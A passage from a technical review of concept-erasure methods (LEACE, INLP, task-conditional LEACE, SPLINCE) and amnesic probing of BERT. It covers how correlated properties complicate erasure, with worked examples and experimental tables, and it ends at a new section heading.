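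Akbari and colleagues saw the same pattern on real tweets. They varied the share of happy tweets labeled African-American English and gave sad tweets the opposite proportions. They then ran Obliviator until probes could predict the race label with only 55 percent accuracy.

| Happy tweets with the African-American English label | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy after erasure |
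|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment were unrelated, erasing race caused a loss of less than one percentage point. At the strongest correlation, the loss was almost 15 points. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed sampling, which gives Obliviator a biased estimate of how race and sentiment are related. But the loss also occurred in the simulation, where the dependence was real. An eraser is fitted only to the data it is given, so it treats a correlation created by skewed sampling the same way as a real one.

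Manifold constraints reduce the damage but do not prevent it. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 facial attributes from image representations and measured the effect on five others. MANCE kept the average loss of accuracy on those five within one percentage point for 39 of the 40 erased attributes when the five were the least correlated with the erased attribute, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. Obliviator stayed within the same limit for 15 attributes in the first case and 2 in the second.

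Removing the last traces of a concept can be especially damaging to other information. When LEOPARD kept 50 dimensions of BERT's biography representations instead of 150, gender accuracy fell by another 1.8 percentage points, but occupation accuracy fell by 11.4. Some of the drop in occupation accuracy may come from having fewer dimensions.

In amnesic probing, a nonlinear eraser therefore removes the concept more completely but also removes more of the other information. If the model's behaviour doesn't change after erasure, this is stronger evidence that the model does not use the concept. But a drop in performance is weaker evidence that it does, because losing the other information could also have caused the drop.

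The classifier in the earlier example uses only the task feature m. If m agrees with the concept p in 90 percent of cases and there is no noise, the classifier still gets every answer right after LEACE, but p also remains readable. If an eraser removed p completely, the classifier would have to answer "+1" equally often for both values of p, and its accuracy could not exceed 60 percent. A researcher would see accuracy drop by at least 40 percentage points even though the classifier had never used p.

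## Choosing what to remove when properties are correlated

The erasers described so far are all designed to make the concept unpredictable. When the concept is correlated with another property, even the best eraser can do this only by also deleting information about that property, so some researchers have chosen a different goal.

### A verb that reveals its number

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two verbs. In an invented sample, 70 percent of the words are the singular "goes" and the other 30 percent are the plural "walk". The representation has two dimensions, one for the verb and one for its grammatical number.

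The obvious way to erase number is to delete the number dimension. But the verb dimension remains, and in this sample the verb determines the number. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The verb carries

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

of information about number, which is all the uncertainty there was. To reduce this to zero, an eraser would have to delete the verb dimension too, and nothing would be left.

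Measuring the remaining information does not even help a researcher find the right dimension to delete. If the researcher deleted the verb dimension by mistake, the number dimension would remain, and it also carries 0.88 bits about number, so the mistaken deletion would get the same score as the correct one.

### Measuring information after recombination

Guerner and colleagues solve this by breaking the correlation before they measure. They split each representation into a concept part, which the eraser deletes, and a remainder, which it keeps. They then pair remainders with concept parts at random, as if the two were independent. In the two-verb example, this produces combinations that never occurred in the sample:

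| Verb | Number | Word | Share in the sample | Share after recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | singular | goes | 70% | 49% |
| go | plural | go | 0% | 21% |
| walk | singular | walks | 0% | 21% |
| walk | plural | walk | 30% | 9% |

Both verbs are now singular 70 percent of the time, so the verb carries no information about number. Deleting the number dimension therefore leaves 0 bits of information about number, while deleting the verb dimension by mistake leaves 0.88 bits.

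For a real language model, Guerner and colleagues use the model's own predictions instead of a probe. They take the remainder from one context, combine it with concept parts from many other contexts, and average the model's probabilities for the next word. If the average probability is higher for singular verbs with some remainders and for plural verbs with others, the remainder still carries information about grammatical number.

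They define four properties of a good split, each measured by a ratio that should be close to 1. In the table, I is the information in the original representations and I* is the information after recombination.

| Property | Requirement | Ratio | Mean for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remainder carries no information about the concept | 1 − I*(concept; remainder) / I(concept; representation) | 0.64 |
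| Encapsulation | The concept part carries all the information about the concept | I*(concept; concept part) / I(concept; representation) | 0.50 |
| Containment | The concept part carries no other information about the next word | 1 − I*(word; concept part) / I(word; representation), for a known concept value | 0.77 |
| Stability | The remainder keeps all the other information about the next word | I*(word; remainder) / I(word; representation), for a known concept value | 0.83 |

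The means cover verb number in English, adjective gender in French, and opinions about four aspects of restaurants, such as food and noise, in GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. LEACE did best on verb number, where its erasure ratio was 0.78 in GPT-2 and 0.76 in Llama 2 and it removed almost no other information. For the restaurant concepts, the ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.84.

Erasure ratios measured with recombination were often higher than those from the ordinary measurement, which doesn't use it. In one restaurant case, the ratio was 0.74 with recombination and 0.27 without it. Much of the apparent failure in that case came from correlated information in the remainder, and LEACE had found the concept's direction better than the ordinary measurement suggested.

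With an erasure ratio of 0.64, about a third of the information survives on average. Guerner and colleagues say they cannot easily tell whether this happens because correlations led LEACE to the wrong direction or because the model encodes the concept nonlinearly. The first problem calls for better data, and the second for a nonlinear eraser.

Guerner and colleagues use the ratios only to grade splits that LEACE has already found. Finding the best-scoring split directly would take too much computation, because it would require summing over all pairs of concept parts and remainders at every step. They assume that the two parts are independent so that the correct split gets the best score, but they concede that this is probably never true in practice.

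### What the task label already reveals

He and colleagues consider hospitals that want to share numerical representations of medical images so that others can train a classifier for one diagnosis, without revealing anything else about the patients. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess other facts that are correlated with it. He and colleagues call this imputation, and an eraser cannot prevent it without hiding the diagnosis too.

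They therefore try to prevent only conditional leakage, the information about the concept that remains among examples with the same task label. To separate the two sources, they split the covariance between the representation x and the concept label z:

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(t₁ − t₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of examples with task label 1. Among examples with task label 0, c₀ is the covariance between x and z, t₀ is the share with concept label 1, and μ₀ is the mean representation. The symbols c₁, t₁ and μ₁ are the same quantities for task label 1. The terms with c₀ and c₁ are the within-label part of the covariance. The last term is the label-mediated part, which arises because examples with different task labels differ both in their representations and in how often they have the concept.

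In the earlier example, the task is to predict m, and m agrees with the concept p in 90 percent of cases. With both labels coded as 0 and 1, q is 0.5 and t₁ − t₀ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The mean representations are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8), so their difference is (2, 1.6).

| Part of the covariance | m | p |
|---|---|---|
| Within-label | 0 | 0.18 |
| Label-mediated: 0.25 × 0.8 × (2, 1.6) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
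| Total | 0.40 | 0.50 |

LEACE deletes the direction of the total, (0.40, 0.50), which is parallel to (0.8, 1), the direction whose removal ruined the task classifier. The within-label part points along p alone, so deleting only that part would leave m untouched.

### Why the two targets conflict

Global guardedness is linear guardedness across the whole dataset, while within-label guardedness is linear guardedness among examples that share a task label. He and colleagues prove that a representation cannot have both if the task and concept are correlated and a linear classifier can still tell the task labels apart by their average scores.

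Consider any linear score for the task. Under within-label guardedness, its average depends only on the task label. Call it g₀ for task label 0 and g₁ for task label 1. If 90 percent of the examples with the concept have task label 1, and 10 percent of those without it do, then the average score is

- 0.1g₀ + 0.9g₁ among examples with the concept
- 0.9g₀ + 0.1g₁ among examples without it

These averages differ by 0.8(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness requires them to be equal, so g₁ must equal g₀, which means the score no longer separates the task labels on average. The same argument works for any correlation if we replace 0.8 with the difference between the two shares, which He and colleagues call β.

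A globally guarded score that still separates the task labels must therefore depend on the concept within at least one label. The classifier that uses m is an example, since its input after LEACE is a multiple of m − 0.8p. Its average score in each concept group is zero only because the erasure lowered the scores in one group and raised them in the other.

A perfect nonlinear eraser faces the same conflict. If the representation is independent of a correlated concept but still carries information about the task, anyone who knows the task label can learn something about the concept from the representation. This can happen even without a correlation. Suppose the task and concept labels are independent coin flips, and the representation is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The representation alone does not help to predict the concept, but together with the task label it determines the concept.

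LEACE can also leave linear information about a concept among examples with the same task label when β is zero. It deletes one direction for a two-valued concept, but the concept may have a different direction for each task label. For example, a model might encode gender along one direction in biographies of nurses and along another in biographies of surgeons. Deleting a weighted average of the two directions would remove neither completely.

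### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which applies the LEACE formula to c₀ and c₁ instead of the total covariance. It deletes one direction if c₀ and c₁ are parallel and two if they are not. It changes the representations less than any other affine map that removes the linear information about the concept within each task label. Fitting it requires task and concept labels, but applying it to new examples does not.

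By design, the method does not guarantee global guardedness. After erasure, the representation's covariance with the concept is t₁ − t₀ times its covariance with the task. A linear probe for the concept can therefore still beat a constant guess, but only by using the task information.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity. The concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to drain the air, so it reveals a patient's treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88 percent showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without a tube. The representations came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

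After LEACE, a linear probe for tubes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the method guarantees. The results were different on new patients. All figures in the table below are AUROCs, and those for tubes come from the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network unless stated otherwise.

| Measurement on new patients | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
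|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, images with the same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE made the linear classifier for pneumothorax much worse, yet classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of that drop in performance, and classifiers could detect tubes among these patients about as well as after LEACE. Neither method stops nonlinear classifiers from detecting tubes, which explains most of the detection that remained.

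A common check, comparing the AUROC on all images with the AUROC from the diagnosis alone, would have missed the leak. The diagnosis alone predicts tubes with an AUROC of 0.886, so an auditor might take LEACE's 0.804 as proof that the representations contain no further information about tubes. The same comparison would rate task-conditional LEACE as leaking more, because its AUROC of 0.857 reflects more of the information about tubes that the diagnosis already provides.

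As the proof predicts, LEACE hurt the linear classifier most on images that showed both a pneumothorax and a tube. Before erasure, the classifier ranked a pneumothorax with a tube above an image with neither 95 percent of the time, and a pneumothorax without a tube 89 percent of the time. After LEACE, these figures were 61 and 81 percent, so treated patients had become harder to diagnose than untreated ones. The neural network's performance fell only slightly, which shows that LEACE hid the correlated information from linear classifiers without removing it.

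Task-conditional LEACE had to estimate one of its directions, in a space of 768 dimensions, from only about 100 images that showed a tube without a pneumothorax. This may explain why logistic regression detected tubes slightly better after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE. When He and colleagues instead fitted both erasers on the test images, logistic regression reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE.

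They also tested a third method, which other researchers had proposed for medical images. It takes the average difference between images with and without a tube and subtracts it from every image with a tube. This difference includes the effect of the pneumothorax that usually accompanies a tube, so the subtraction overcorrects. Among images with the same diagnosis, neural networks detected tubes better after this "protection" than before, by 0.066 to 0.142 across three image models.

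### When the correlation is weak

The chest X-rays provide only one strongly correlated pair, so He and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the concept. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684.

LEACE barely reduced conditional leakage. Averaged over the pairs, the AUROC for the concept among images with the same task label was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. Nonlinear information again accounted for most of this leakage. With CLIP representations, a logistic regression given the task label reached an AUROC of only 0.579.

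LEACE damaged the linear task classifiers slightly on average, and the damage grew with the correlation. About four fifths of it was in comparisons between an image with the concept and one without it. Because He and colleagues could predict this part from the unerased representations with an average error of about 0.003 in AUROC, researchers can estimate it before they run global erasure.

The choice of target matters mainly when the correlation is strong. Among the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of this damage. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, perhaps because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

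### SPLINCE and the covariance with the task

Holstege and colleagues keep global guardedness but add a constraint to protect the task. Their eraser, SPLINCE, sets the representation's covariance with the concept to zero and leaves its covariance with the task label unchanged. It uses an oblique projection that removes the same direction as LEACE but projects onto a different subspace. Such a projection exists unless the two covariances point in the same direction.

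The conflict that He and colleagues proved still applies when the covariance is kept. SPLINCE is designed to preserve a linear task signal, so for at least one task label, it must leave linear information about a correlated concept among the examples with that label.

It also cannot help a linear classifier newly trained without a weight penalty. Holstege and colleagues themselves show that, in that case, all erasers that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions. Suppose P and Q are two such erasers. They merge the same sets of points, so some invertible linear map A turns P's output into Q's. A classifier with weights w on Q's output gives the same scores as one with weights Aᵀw on P's output. Training can reach either set of weights, so both erasers allow the same classifiers. A penalty on large weights breaks this equivalence because w and Aᵀw can have different lengths.

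Experiments support this. On the chest X-rays, linear classifiers trained after SPLINCE differed from those trained after LEACE by at most 0.009 in AUROC. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compares the two methods on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, with background as the erased concept. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst, fell from 56.5 percent before erasure to 13.7 percent after either method.

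Pont and Garth get better results by separating the task from the concept before erasure. They train a transformation of the representations so that erasing the concept lowers a task probe's accuracy as little as possible, and then apply an ordinary eraser. With this preparation, worst-group accuracy was 74.5 percent after LEACE and 74.2 percent after SPLINCE. Both figures exceed the accuracy before erasure, so the transformation must have done more than prevent a loss of accuracy. Because it changes the representations before they are erased, this approach suits new classifiers better than tests of an existing network.

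### Different results in a frozen network

Erasers that delete the same direction can still have different effects on a frozen network, because its later layers cannot adjust their weights to the eraser. For the example with m and p, the table compares two frozen classifiers that predict m. One uses only m, while the other uses only p and so relies entirely on the concept.

| Eraser | Deleted direction | Accuracy of the classifier that reads m | Accuracy of the classifier that reads p |
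|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98% | 88% |
| Mean projection or LEACE | (0.8, 1) | 66% | 34% |
| SPLINCE | (0.8, 1) | 66% | 66% |
| Task-conditional LEACE | (0, 1) | 98% | 98% |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 1) | 98% | 50% |

A retrained linear classifier would get 66 percent accuracy after mean projection, LEACE or SPLINCE. The frozen classifier that uses p gets 34 percent after LEACE because its new input is a negative multiple of m − 0.8p. SPLINCE makes the multiple positive. For the frozen classifier that uses m, SPLINCE restores the covariance with the task but amplifies the noise by the same factor, so accuracy does not improve.

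Task-conditional LEACE correctly leaves the classifier that doesn't use the concept unchanged, but it improves the one that does. Like LEACE, it replaces what it deletes with the best linear estimate from the rest of the representation. Here that estimate is 0.64m, which predicts the task better than p did. A researcher looking for a drop in accuracy would conclude that neither classifier uses p.

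Only the last eraser in the table gives the right answer for both classifiers. It finds a direction from the within-label covariance and removes it by orthogonal projection, which sets p to zero. This works because m and p are perpendicular and are correlated only through the task label, but real networks may meet neither condition.

### Deciding which correlations belong to the concept

Each target requires the researcher to decide in advance which correlations an eraser should remove.

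| Target | What the researcher must supply | Correlated information it allows to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Global guardedness (LEACE) | Concept labels | None that a linear classifier could use to predict the concept |
| Global guardedness with task covariance (SPLINCE) | Concept and task labels | The covariance with the task, provided the concept stays globally guarded |
| Within-label guardedness (task-conditional LEACE) | Concept and task labels | Any that runs through the task label |
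| Erasure after recombination (Guerner and colleagues) | Words for each concept value, and the assumption that the concept can vary independently of everything else | Any in the remainder that does not affect the model's choice between those words |

Within-label guardedness is unsuitable when the concept determines the task label. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the correct verb form depends on the subject's grammatical number. If the task is to choose between "lock" and "locks", all examples with the label "locks" have singular subjects. Number does not vary within a label, so c₀ and c₁ are zero and the eraser deletes nothing. The model's behaviour would stay the same no matter how much it used number.

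In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show that the right choice depends on what caused the data. They call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a property if changing only that property in the input would not change the output. They then ask what pattern the outputs of such a classifier should show in ordinary, unaltered data.

In one example, a classifier predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the film's genre should not affect the prediction. Because the reviewer's opinion causes the text, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. They may still be correlated with genre overall, for instance because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings.

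In another example, a classifier predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and the sentiment of the review should not matter. Here the text causes the votes. Suppose people who buy books write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. The predictions of an invariant classifier must then be independent of sentiment overall. Veitch and colleagues point out that this condition is generally incompatible with the within-label condition, and that enforcing the wrong one can remove more information than necessary. Fairness researchers call the overall condition demographic parity and the within-label condition equalized odds.

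Passing the right test still does not prove that a classifier ignores the property. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that invariance implies conditional independence, but conditional independence does not indicate how close a classifier is to invariance. For example, suppose half of all examples have a feature unrelated to the concept, and a classifier answers "yes" when either the concept or that feature is present, but not both. It answers "yes" half the time whether or not the concept is present, yet changing the concept always changes its answer.

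Editing the input text avoids the need to choose a statistical target, because the editor decides what counts as the concept. Guerner and colleagues checked erasure against such edits from CEBaB, a benchmark in which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change the opinion about one aspect, such as the food, and leave everything else alone. The resulting change in a sentiment classifier's predictions is the true effect, and an eraser should produce a similar change.

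For five-star ratings, the error in the direction of LEACE's estimated effects was 0.77 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa and 1.00 for GPT-2. Guerner and colleagues then replaced the concept part with one from a review with a different opinion instead of deleting it. This reduced the error to 0.58 for BERT and 0.59 for RoBERTa, but only to 0.99 for GPT-2.

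## Amnesic probing: removing grammatical information from BERT

Elazar and colleagues drew causal conclusions from their amnesic probing experiments on BERT. They concluded that BERT relies on parts of speech, named entities and grammatical relations when it predicts words, but that it does not rely on phrase boundaries, at least in its output layer. They ran two controls to rule out other explanations, and the strength of each conclusion depends on what those controls can detect.

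### The experiment

The researchers used BERT-base, whose representations each have 768 numbers. For each property, they fitted INLP on 100,000 labelled words and applied it to the last layer's representations, just before the output layer.

The amnesic probing study examined six properties of words. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the word "boy" is a noun (coarse part of speech), a singular noun (fine part of speech) and the subject of the verb (dependency relation). The next two properties are whether a word starts a phrase, as "The" does, and whether it ends one, as "keys" does. The sixth is whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place or other entity.

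They measured how often BERT's highest-scoring word was correct. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's word probabilities before and after the erasure. The divergence is zero if no probability changes, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

The table gives results for the unmasked setting, where the input contains the word BERT has to predict. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

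| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word accuracy after INLP | After random deletion | After returning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
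| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Erasing coarse part of speech lowered word accuracy by 32 percentage points, while erasing phrase boundaries did not lower it at all, although probes could identify them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy. The divergence was 3.21 for coarse part of speech and only 0.01 for each kind of phrase boundary, so erasing phrase boundaries hardly changed even the probabilities of words that BERT did not rank first.

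### Deleting random directions

Any projection deletes information, so accuracy may drop for reasons unrelated to the grammatical property being removed. Elazar and colleagues therefore also deleted as many random directions as INLP removed. If this lowers accuracy less than INLP does, they conclude that INLP removed directions that matter for the task. They see no evidence that the model uses the property if the random deletion lowers accuracy by a similar amount or more.

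Coarse part of speech passes this test easily, since removing 264 random directions lowered performance by only 4.5 points. The result for dependency relations is much weaker. INLP deleted 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, which leaves little information of any kind. Performance fell by 87 points, only 5 more than with random deletion. That difference may not be stable, because *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that removing random directions did more damage than INLP for dependency relations and fine part of speech.

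The control matches the number of directions deleted but not how much the representations vary along them. On average, k random directions in a d-dimensional space contain k/d of the total variance, a general result used in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026). For 22 directions, the number deleted to remove information about phrase ends, this is about 3 percent. Directions that a probe selects can contain far more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), one learned direction contained between 1.6 and 4.8 percent of the variance, depending on the representation, while random directions averaged between 0.05 and 0.26 percent. Whatever a high-variance direction encodes, deleting it may disturb a model more than deleting a random one.

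Deleting random directions is an even milder comparison in larger models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a model with 5,120-dimensional representations, in which two random four-dimensional subspaces overlap by only 0.08 percent on average. Deleting a few random directions is therefore unlikely to affect any particular feature.

Removing random directions also cannot show whether INLP deleted correlated features, because random directions are not chosen to align with those features. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical role.

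A more serious correlation is between part of speech and the identity of the word itself. Part of speech separates "the" and "a" from "dog" and "run", and the output layer has to make the same distinction to choose a word. An eraser that hides part of speech must therefore hide some of the information about which word is correct. In an appendix, Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that information about word identity is central to BERT's task and highly correlated with part of speech.

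In a related test in the same appendix, the researchers gave each distinct word an arbitrary label, following the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, and ran INLP on those labels. A probe can learn the labels by recognising words, although they have no grammatical meaning. Erasing them reduced word accuracy faster than random deletion did, but more slowly than erasing the real properties. Elazar and colleagues consider this an unsuitable control because it removes the information that word prediction needs. Still, the test shows that a trained eraser can do more damage than random deletion without removing any grammatical property.

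### Returning the label

The second control addresses correlated features. Elazar and colleagues gave each value of the property its own list of 32 learned numbers, attached the correct list to each erased representation and retrained the output layer. They take a recovery in accuracy as evidence that the missing property is enough to explain the damage. If accuracy does not recover, INLP must have removed something that the label cannot replace.

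Accuracy recovered to above its original level for four of the six properties. However, attaching labels to intact representations and retraining also raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so that higher level is a better baseline. Coarse part of speech and phrase boundaries recovered to that baseline or close to it, while fine part of speech fell about 5 points short. Dependency relations fell more than 20 points short, and Elazar and colleagues accept that INLP removed unrelated features along with them.

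They also concede that a full recovery does not prove that INLP removed only the property. The retrained output layer may be using the label to make up for other losses. The earlier worked example shows this effect. Its task classifier uses only the task feature m, not the concept p, but LEACE reduces its accuracy from 97.7 to about 66 percent by leaving only m − 0.8p, plus noise. If a researcher then supplies the true value of p, a new linear classifier can add 0.8p back and recover m, which brings accuracy back up to 97.0 percent.

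The classifier would therefore pass the label-return control even though it never used p. It would also pass the other control if m and p were two dimensions among hundreds, because deleting one random direction would barely affect m. Together, the two controls can detect general damage and the loss of information that the label cannot restore, but they cannot distinguish a model that uses a concept from one that uses a correlated feature.

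Retraining also complicates the result, because an output layer that has adapted to the erased representations might recover some accuracy without any labels. Elazar and colleagues do not report results for retraining without labels.

### When BERT has to infer the word

In the unmasked setting, BERT only has to reproduce a word that is already in the input. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment in the harder masked setting, which BERT is mostly trained on. BERT's accuracy in that setting was about 57 percent before any erasure.

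| Property | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after INLP | After random deletion | After returning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 820 | 4.67% | 4.67% | 20.5% |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% | 59.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Named entities | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% | 60.4% |
| Phrase start | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Phrase end | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% | 60.8% |

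For dependency relations, INLP and random deletion led to exactly the same accuracy and the same divergence, 7.77. The 820 directions removed exceed the 768 dimensions of the space, and Elazar and colleagues note that no information was left. If every representation is reduced to zero, the output layer gives the same answer for every word, whichever method was used. By the researchers' own rule, this result is not evidence that BERT uses dependency relations. The 20.5 percent accuracy after the label is restored is therefore roughly what an output layer can achieve from the dependency label alone.

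By this rule, the results in this setting also suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries, whereas the unmasked results suggested that it does not. The effect is small. Erasing phrase ends caused a drop of 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, and the divergence was about three times as large.

Erasing coarse part of speech again gave the clearest result, and Elazar and colleagues examined which words BERT then got wrong. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns or verbs, for instance "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after.

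This pattern is better evidence than the overall drop, because general damage would not obviously turn grammatical words into nouns and verbs. Random deletion left accuracy on determiners unchanged. But the pattern doesn't distinguish the loss of part of speech from the loss of word identity. English has few determiners and conjunctions, so knowing that a word belongs to one of these classes nearly identifies it, and erasing its part of speech also erases much of the information about which word it is. This is less of a problem for nouns, which are so numerous that part of speech does little to identify the word.

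The researchers also erased the distinction between one part of speech and all the others, using 60 rounds of INLP each time so that the number of rounds could not explain differences in the results. Overall accuracy fell by 5.9 points when they erased the distinction between determiners and other words, and by 1.2 points when they did the same for nouns. Random deletion lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

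### When nothing changes

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, give reason to doubt seemingly clear negative findings like the phrase-boundary result in the unmasked setting. They chose a task in which they knew what determines the correct answer. Each example replaces a noun phrase with a more general, more specific or unrelated one, and a model has to decide whether the new sentence follows from the old one. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" does not imply "No animals bark". The answer depends only on how the two phrases are related and on whether the context reverses the direction of the inference.

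One version of RoBERTa answered 79.8 percent of these examples correctly. When Rozanova and colleagues erased both features together with INLP, the model's accuracy rose by 0.3 points. They then erased the correct answer itself. A probe's accuracy at predicting the answer fell from 78 to 41 percent, yet the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. A second version of RoBERTa lost 16.5 points in the same test, so this failure did not occur in every model.

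After the erasure, the model's answers still matched the supposedly erased label about 78 percent of the time, so the representation must still have contained the label, even though INLP's probes no longer detected it. The model might have solved the task without the two features, through a shortcut the researchers had overlooked, but that cannot explain this result.

Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removes too little when a property has few values and the representation has many dimensions, especially if the model stores the information redundantly. They point out that the properties for which Elazar and colleagues found no effect fit this description. As an alternative, they propose *mnestic probing*, which keeps only the directions that INLP would delete. The model's accuracy rose sharply with the first few directions for the correct answer, much faster than with random directions.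 Three random directions sometimes restored full accuracy and sometimes fell far short, so a single random draw is an unreliable baseline.

Another possibility is that BERT uses phrase boundaries before the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggested this and tested it by erasing each property at every layer in turn. In the masked setting, erasing phrase starts did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, although the loss was small, and erasing phrase ends did the most at layer 6. The unmasked result at the last layer therefore applies only to what the output layer uses.

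The layer experiments also showed that the layers where probes can detect a property are not always those where erasing it matters most. For masked words, erasing coarse part of speech was most harmful around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could detect it accurately only towards the end of the network. For unmasked words, probes could detect it at every layer, but the largest loss, 41 points, came at layer 11. Small losses at earlier layers are hard to interpret because later layers can restore what INLP removed.

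An average over all words can also hide an effect. Belinkov describes an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's representations. Overall word prediction hardly changed, but the model did better on sentences designed to test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Similarly, phrase boundaries could matter for a small group of words without changing BERT's overall accuracy much.

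### What each result leaves open

Barez and colleagues note that amnesic probing assumes an eraser can remove a property's information without removing other information. If that assumption fails, each result has several possible explanations.

| Result of the erasure | Explanations that remain open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | The model uses the concept. |
| | The model uses a correlated feature that the eraser also deleted. |
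| | The erasure did general damage, by deleting too much or by producing vectors unlike those the model normally processes. |
| Behaviour does not change | The model does not use the concept. |
| | The model uses a copy that linear probes cannot find, such as a nonlinear one. |
| | The model uses the concept at another layer, or obtains it from another position in the text. |
| | The model uses the concept too rarely to affect the average. |

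For some properties, the controls narrow the first group of explanations. For coarse part of speech, general damage probably explains at most a small part of the loss, so the main question is whether the rest comes from removing the concept or its correlates. Kumar and colleagues showed with their clean classifiers that correlates alone can make accuracy collapse, and neither BERT control rules this out. For dependency relations, general damage explains most, and possibly all, of the loss.

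The open explanations for phrase boundaries are in the second group. The control with random directions doesn't help here, because it measures damage, and removing phrase-boundary information caused none. A researcher would need to check for nonlinear copies of that information, erase it at several layers and look separately at the words that depend on it most.

### Probe accuracy and behavioural effect

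The study's main claim is about probing, and it requires less evidence than a claim about any single property. Elazar and colleagues found that probe accuracy did not predict the effect of erasure across the six properties in the unmasked setting (rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). For example, probes identified phrase starts better than dependency relations, yet erasing phrase starts did no harm.

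Six properties are too few to establish that probe accuracy is unrelated to the loss of word accuracy, since only a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant. The correlation also depends on how one scores the probes, and it rises to 0.77 if one subtracts the accuracy of guessing from each probe's accuracy. The number of deleted directions predicts the order of the losses perfectly in both the masked and unmasked settings. INLP usually has to delete more directions for properties with more values, and Elazar and colleagues warn that this prevents them from ranking the properties by importance.

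Individual comparisons still support the more limited conclusion that a good probe score does not guarantee an equally large effect on behaviour. The probe for named entities was only 7 points better than guessing, yet erasing that information lowered word accuracy by 11 points. Erasing phrase starts did not lower word accuracy at all, although the probe was 26 points better than guessing. This agrees with Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode properties their task does not require.

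Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch without erasing anything. They followed two Pythia language models through training and measured how sensitive prediction error was to changes along a probe's directions, compared with random directions and the directions of probes trained on arbitrary labels. For part of speech in the larger model, this sensitivity peaked within roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined, though it stayed above the level for arbitrary labels. Probe accuracy, however, usually rose throughout training.

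## Removal experiments repeated with other erasers and checks

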